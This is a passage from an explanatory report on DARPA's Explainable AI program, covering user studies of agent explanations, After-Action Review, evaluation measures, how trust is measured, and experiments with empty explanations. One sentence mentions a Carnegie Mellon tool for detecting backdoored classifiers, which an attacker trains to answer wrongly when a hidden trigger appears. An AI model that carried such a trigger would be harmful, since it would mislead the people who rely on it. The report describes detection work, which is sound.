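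Only people who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People also noticed different things depending on which kind they saw. Eight people noticed that the agent predicted penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had developed this "paranoia" in training, when it sometimes attacked at random and hit its allies. People who had seen the maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

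Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group could do worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other decision points, the people given both explanations did worst and those given none did best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people without explanations used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

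*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, reports that the team suspected people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of its world. The agent had learned how good its actions were, but not what would happen after them. The team then built a second agent for a game made with StarCraft II. This agent predicted the results of its own moves and its opponent's, and chose the move that led to the best outcome. The explanation showed part of this search as a tree of possible futures, which was close to DARPA's idea of explaining the planner as well as the policy.

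In a comparison involving 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, while those who saw only the agent's immediate options made 20. The tree also contained more to comment on, so the count alone does not show that people understood the agent better. The result still encouraged the team to keep the new agent.

The team then noticed that people had to invent a method for studying the agent while trying to understand it. To give them a method, the team adapted the US Army's debriefing process into After-Action Review for AI. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's goal. For each decision, the person says what ought to happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they have learned. At the end, they draw general lessons from all the decisions.

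In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this with 65 people who knew strategy games but not AI. The participants watched the agent lose a game and looked for errors in its reasoning at two points. The explanations contained ten errors. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two new soldiers of a certain type, although the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per round. All participants saw the same explanations, but only 33 followed the review process.

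| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and more people in the review group found each of the ten errors. The process was a clear success, but people who used it still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten. They also spent more time on the task. The errors had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in pilot tests could rarely find the originals. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows the value of a method for using them but does not show how people would have done without them.

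In its 2016 plan for the autonomy area, DARPA gave an after-action review a central place, but only as the occasion for the system to explain itself. Oregon State found that how people conduct the review affects how much they get from the explanations. Alan Fern, who led the team, told Oregon State University that the results impressed DARPA, which extended the team's funding by a year.

### The common problems that DARPA dropped

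The 2016 plan called for common problems to replace this variety of tasks in Phase 2. DARPA told bidders it wanted to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". The shared problems would vary and become harder, so that teams could not tune their systems to a single test. Gunning also asked bidders to consider problems that might grow into an open international competition.

In November 2017, DARPA had seven candidates:

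| Area | Type of task | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics | Visual question answering | MovieQA (questions about movies), CLEVR (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes) |
| Data analytics | Activity recognition | ActivityNet (videos of human activities) |
| Autonomy | Strategy games | StarCraft II, ELF-MiniRTS (a small game built for research) |
| Autonomy | Vehicle control | ArduPilot, a driving simulator |

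The schedule in the same slides still had the teams testing their systems "against common problems" in Phase 2. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote instead that the evaluations would use "challenge problems selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator", which allowed each team to have its own. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues wrote that it "quickly became clear" that exploring a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable.

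That is a reasonable argument. Texas A&M's method for explaining news classifiers and SRI's heat maps had little in common, and a shared task would probably have suited one much better than the other. Teams would also have had to rebuild their models and interfaces for new data halfway through the program instead of improving the ones they had.

Four teams were already working on visual question answering, and three had chosen StarCraft II. DARPA could have set a common problem for each of these groups, which would have allowed some comparison with fewer drawbacks than a single task for everyone.

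SRI and Raytheon BBN both asked people to predict whether a visual question answering system would answer correctly. BBN's handwritten rules of thumb and SRI's explanations both helped somewhat, but the teams used different systems and procedures, so the results do not establish which kind of explanation works better. Each study can show whether an explanation helped on its own task, but the program had no common scale for ranking the eleven approaches.

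This undermined DARPA's aim of letting later developers choose between accuracy and explanation, because they would need to know how the techniques perform on the same task. The common problems could have supplied real data for Gunning's notional chart.

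## How the psychology team and the government evaluator judged explanations

The teams still shared a method for judging explanations after DARPA dropped the common problems. The psychology team at IHMC developed most of the method, and NRL turned it into a template for experiments.

### What the psychology team owed and delivered

DARPA required the TA2 team to deliver a draft summary of psychological theories of explanation after 6 months, a final summary after 12, and a computational model after 24. The model was to be software that could predict how well an explanation would work on people. In each year of Phase 2, the team had to show that it could predict the performance of the TA1 systems' explanations. DARPA told bidders that the evaluator would not check the model, so the team would have to validate it themselves.

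User studies are slow, and such a model would have spared the teams many of them by picking the most promising of, say, ten designs.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, William Clancey names three colleagues on the small core team: Robert Hoffman of IHMC, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Clancey had written about explanation in the expert systems of the 1980s.

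They finished the literature review in February 2018, about three months early. A year later, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) added nearly 200 references and a section on experiments with human participants. The review draws on philosophy, psychology, linguistics, research on teams and the history of tutoring software. Some of its points directly affect design. For example, whether an explanation is good depends on the learner's goals, and explaining something people already understand can make them doubt their understanding. The team also urged AI researchers to describe their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including the instructions and control conditions.

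The team never produced the computational model. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues called it "a bridge too far" and wrote that the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had lowered its expectations by 2019, when Gunning and Aha published a schedule that listed IHMC as developing a "theoretical model" and no longer mentioned software.

The managers did not explain the failure in detail, but two difficulties seem likely. The first is that software that predicts the effect of an explanation would also have to represent the user. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argued in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that a statement becomes an explanation only in an interaction, depending on what the user knows, needs and wants to do. The second is that each team worked on its own tasks, so the psychologists would have had to test a single model against results that were hard to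 compare.

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, published soon after the program ended, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed a narrower model that predicts what people conclude from saliency maps. The three had earlier described the Bayesian teaching method that Rutgers used. Their theory assumes that before people see an explanation, they expect an AI to decide as they would. They then compare the map with the explanation they would have given themselves. If someone would have pointed to a bird's beak and the map highlights a branch, that person becomes less sure that the AI will give the same answer. The theory uses the degree of similarity to predict what people will expect the AI to do, and its predictions matched the expectations of participants in a pre-registered study. However, it covers only saliency maps and does not predict whether what people infer from them will help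 them do a job.

### IHMC's model of explanation

The descriptive model traces the path from an explanation to its effects:

1. The user learns how to operate the system and forms an initial mental model of it.
2. The system makes a recommendation or decision and explains it.
3. The explanation changes the user's mental model.
4. A better mental model helps the user and the system perform better together.
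5. The user's early trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust, and the user relies on the system only where that makes sense.

Suppose an operator thinks a drone turned back because of a storm, then learns from the explanation that its battery was low. The operator stops assuming that the drone avoids storms, and so keeps it on the ground on the next stormy day.

Researchers can take measurements at each step, which NRL needed. But the model does not specify how much an explanation will change a belief, or how much the new belief will improve performance, so researchers could not use it to make the predictions DARPA had planned.

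The links between the steps are also hypotheses. In Oregon State's experiment with the tank game, people who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent better but were no better at predicting its moves. The psychologists cited older research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the IHMC group called its early model "deficient" as psychology, though still useful for deciding what to measure. The group added a second model without fixed stages, in which people may become curious, look for information and revise their account of the system several times.

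### The five measures

Gunning and Aha listed five measures of explanation effectiveness. NRL's framework also included measuring each machine-learning model's accuracy, to check whether making the model explainable had reduced it.

| Measure | Question | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Does the explanation have the qualities of a good explanation, such as clarity? | Independent researchers complete a checklist |
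| Satisfaction | Do users feel that they understand the system? | Users rate statements after working with it |
| Mental model | Do users understand the system and know what it will do? | Predictions, interviews or diagrams |
| Task performance | Do users do the job better? | Correct decisions, time taken |
| Appropriate trust | Do users know when to rely on the system? | Comparing what they accept with what is correct |

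IHMC used almost the same questions to assess an explanation's goodness and users' satisfaction with it, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness from the explanation alone, while users judge satisfaction after trying to do something with the explanation. The two judgments can differ because a clear and precise explanation may still leave out what a particular user needed.

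Judges may also disagree about goodness, so a single judge's checklist is weak evidence. In *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people rated the same explanations on a five-point scale. More than half of the explanations received at least one rating of poor or very poor and at least one of good or very good. For 32 of them, the ratings covered the whole scale.

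IHMC tested its satisfaction scale before recommending it. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly researchers, rated nine draft statements on how essential they were. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it. Eight students and junior researchers from IHMC then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

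Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but their evidence was weak. The difference between the ratings of good and bad explanations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the eight raters came from the team's own institute. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly false, so a scale that detects them may not detect one that is fluent and true but useless.

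Mental models take more work to assess, because users have to demonstrate their understanding. They might predict the system's next decision, say how confident they are and give a reason. Researchers can also split an expert's explanation into separate claims and measure what share of them the user knows. The IHMC group found six claims in an expert's account of cruise control. The group recommended using more than one method, because the results can differ, and suggested that 10 to 12 participants could be enough for this part of a study.

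Understanding an AI system is different from doing a task well. Turek described a study in which Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition. That helps someone checking the algorithm, but a patient would care more about the diagnosis.

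### Measuring appropriate trust

IHMC also produced a trust questionnaire. One of its eight items reads, in part, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Agreement counts as trust, but nobody should say this of a system that makes mistakes. The group recognized that mistrust can be justified and that people may trust a system for one task and not another. A total score cannot show whether users trust the system when they should.

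To find that out, researchers have to look at right and wrong recommendations separately. In this invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. The user decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

| Condition | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74 | 68 |
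| Explanation A | 66 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 94 | 68 |
| Explanation B | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 66 | 84 |

With explanation A, the user becomes less critical, accepting far more recommendations but making the same number of correct decisions. With explanation B, the user accepts fewer recommendations than with no explanation but makes 16 more correct decisions. Measuring trust by total acceptance would therefore favor explanation A.

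### What happened to correctability

DARPA's 2016 list of measures included correctability, marked "extra credit". It covered whether users could identify errors, correct them and keep training the system. DARPA considered this the most sophisticated ability on the list and warned that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine-learning methods of the time. Gunning and Aha reprinted the list in 2019 but did not include correctability among the five measures they gave for the evaluations.

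Some teams pursued it even though DARPA had treated it as optional. Besides Raytheon BBN's experiments with editable explanations, Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems. Berkeley let people give written advice to a self-driving system, which improved its safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues called systems that can take advice "key" to closer collaboration between people and AI.

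### How the experiments were supposed to work

Under the 2016 plan for Phase 2, the evaluator would give each team a problem, training data or a simulator, and a description of what users would have to do. The team would train its model and connect it to the interface. The evaluator might record how many hours of human work this took, since DARPA did not want systems that depended on experts entering knowledge by hand. Users would then perform the tasks with the system's help, while the evaluator measured the model's accuracy and the effect of the explanations.

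DARPA envisioned developers running automated checks whenever they liked, testing explanations perhaps monthly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), and holding more demanding experiments with people once a year. By 2019, Gunning and Aha had concluded that automatic measurement would be convenient but that only experiments with people could establish whether an explanation worked.

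For Phase 1, NRL and IHMC wrote a framework that the teams used as a template for their own experiments. It had four experimental conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people use the team's system, but it explains nothing.
- **With explanation:** the same system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
- **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

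Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. Also testing partial explanations helps show which parts matter. Oregon State's tank experiment made both comparisons.

The control condition guards against reporting a success when users would do better with an ordinary system. Suppose a team's explainable system is right 80% of the time and an ordinary one 90%. Explanations might raise users' accuracy from 80% to 85%, but users who accepted every answer from the ordinary system would be right 90% of the time.

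### From running the tests to grading them

David Aha, an AI researcher at NRL, represented the evaluator in the program's early years. He co-wrote the 2019 overview with Gunning and the report on the Phase 1 evaluations with two employees of the private company Knexus Research. Eric Vorm, who led the evaluation team later, is a cognitive systems engineer, who studies how people and machines work together. By then the evaluator's job had changed, because the teams were designing and running their own user studies.

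For the final year, Vorm's team developed the Explanation Scoring System (ESS), which, despite its name, scores the design of a user study. The evaluators used it to assess the study's task, domain, explanations, explanation interface, users, hypothesis, data collection, and analysis.

This was a practical way to assess such varied projects, because a reviewer can check whether any study used a suitable task and tested a clear hypothesis. A good review can also catch errors that make an explanation look better than it is, such as the statistical error in SRI's study.

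A high ESS score means that a study's result is credible, even if the study found that an explanation did nothing or made people worse at their jobs. A team that scored higher than another had a better-designed experiment, but its explanations might still be less useful. ESS could therefore improve the quality of the evidence, but it didn't replace the common scale for comparing teams that DARPA lost along with the common problems.

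IHMC's team had a separate scorecard, which Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) proposed in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, partly for comparing approaches. It assesses the ways a system helps users work out explanations for themselves, but users still have to try the system before anyone knows whether that help is effective. Researchers in the wider field continued to have trouble making their experiments comparable. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes a 2025 seminar devoted to experimental designs that other researchers could reuse.

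The XAI program did an unusually large amount of user testing, with about 12,700 participants across its three evaluations. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or over Zoom, and the other 10,800 or so took part on their own through services such as Mechanical Turk. A local ethics board and then a Defense Department office reviewed each study.

Hoffman (2022) searched the web for work on explanation from 2018 to 2021 and found just 28 reports with examples of machine-generated explanations. Only six of these varied the type of explanation and measured how well people and the system performed together.

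The total is less impressive as evidence about DARPA's intended users. About 85% of participants were unsupervised, and online marketplaces recruit mainly from the general public. Results from such participants can show whether an explanation is understandable, but they are less informative about intelligence analysts, who know the subject and face serious consequences for mistakes.

### Can an empty explanation satisfy people?

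Turek concluded from the user studies that people prefer systems that explain their decisions. That preference is useful to a designer only if people can tell a good explanation from an empty one. Researchers at the University of Tulsa tested whether people can in two experiments with "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add no useful information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles to compare explanations. During practice, an AI assistant recommended moves. One group received no explanations, and another received empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group was told why the move worked, for instance because a pawn would attack the king and a rook at once. Everyone then solved puzzles without explanations.

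*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a study in which 189 people chose the best age for fictional retirees to claim Social Security, the US public pension. The empty explanations restated that the recommended age would bring the most money. The useful ones gave a reason, for example that someone with a long life ahead should wait for higher monthly payments.

| Average result in the final test | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
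|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score, for speed and few moves (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security error, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who received useful explanations did significantly better than those who received empty ones. Their advantage over people who received no explanations was not significant in chess. In the Social Security test, it was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error.

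Satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference in quality. In chess, the ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups. In the Social Security experiment, people liked the assistant about equally whether its explanations were useful or empty. A statistical test narrowly confirmed that the two average ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

Other ratings were more informative. People who made smaller errors in the Social Security test tended to be more satisfied with their practice and to think the explanations had helped more. But the ratings still did not reliably distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

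The Tulsa researchers wrote their own questions instead of using IHMC's scale, so their experiments are not direct evidence against it. Only one of their three questions about satisfaction with the assistant mentioned its explanations, and IHMC's statements about detail, completeness and usefulness might have picked up more. The experiments also did not test whether people trusted a system appropriately, because the explanations taught them how to solve a problem rather than how a fallible machine-learning system reached its answer.

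Still, the results fit SRI's finding that the explanations people liked best could make errors harder to notice. The IHMC group had warned that people can feel satisfied with an explanation while misunderstanding the system. Designers can use satisfaction to judge whether people will put up with an explanation, but it is a poor guide to whether they have learned from it.

The experiments also suggest a gap in NRL's four conditions, none of which used an empty explanation. A team that compared its explanations only with no explanation could not tell whether users benefited from the content or simply from being given a reason. Shymanski and colleagues suggest using empty explanations as the baseline instead.
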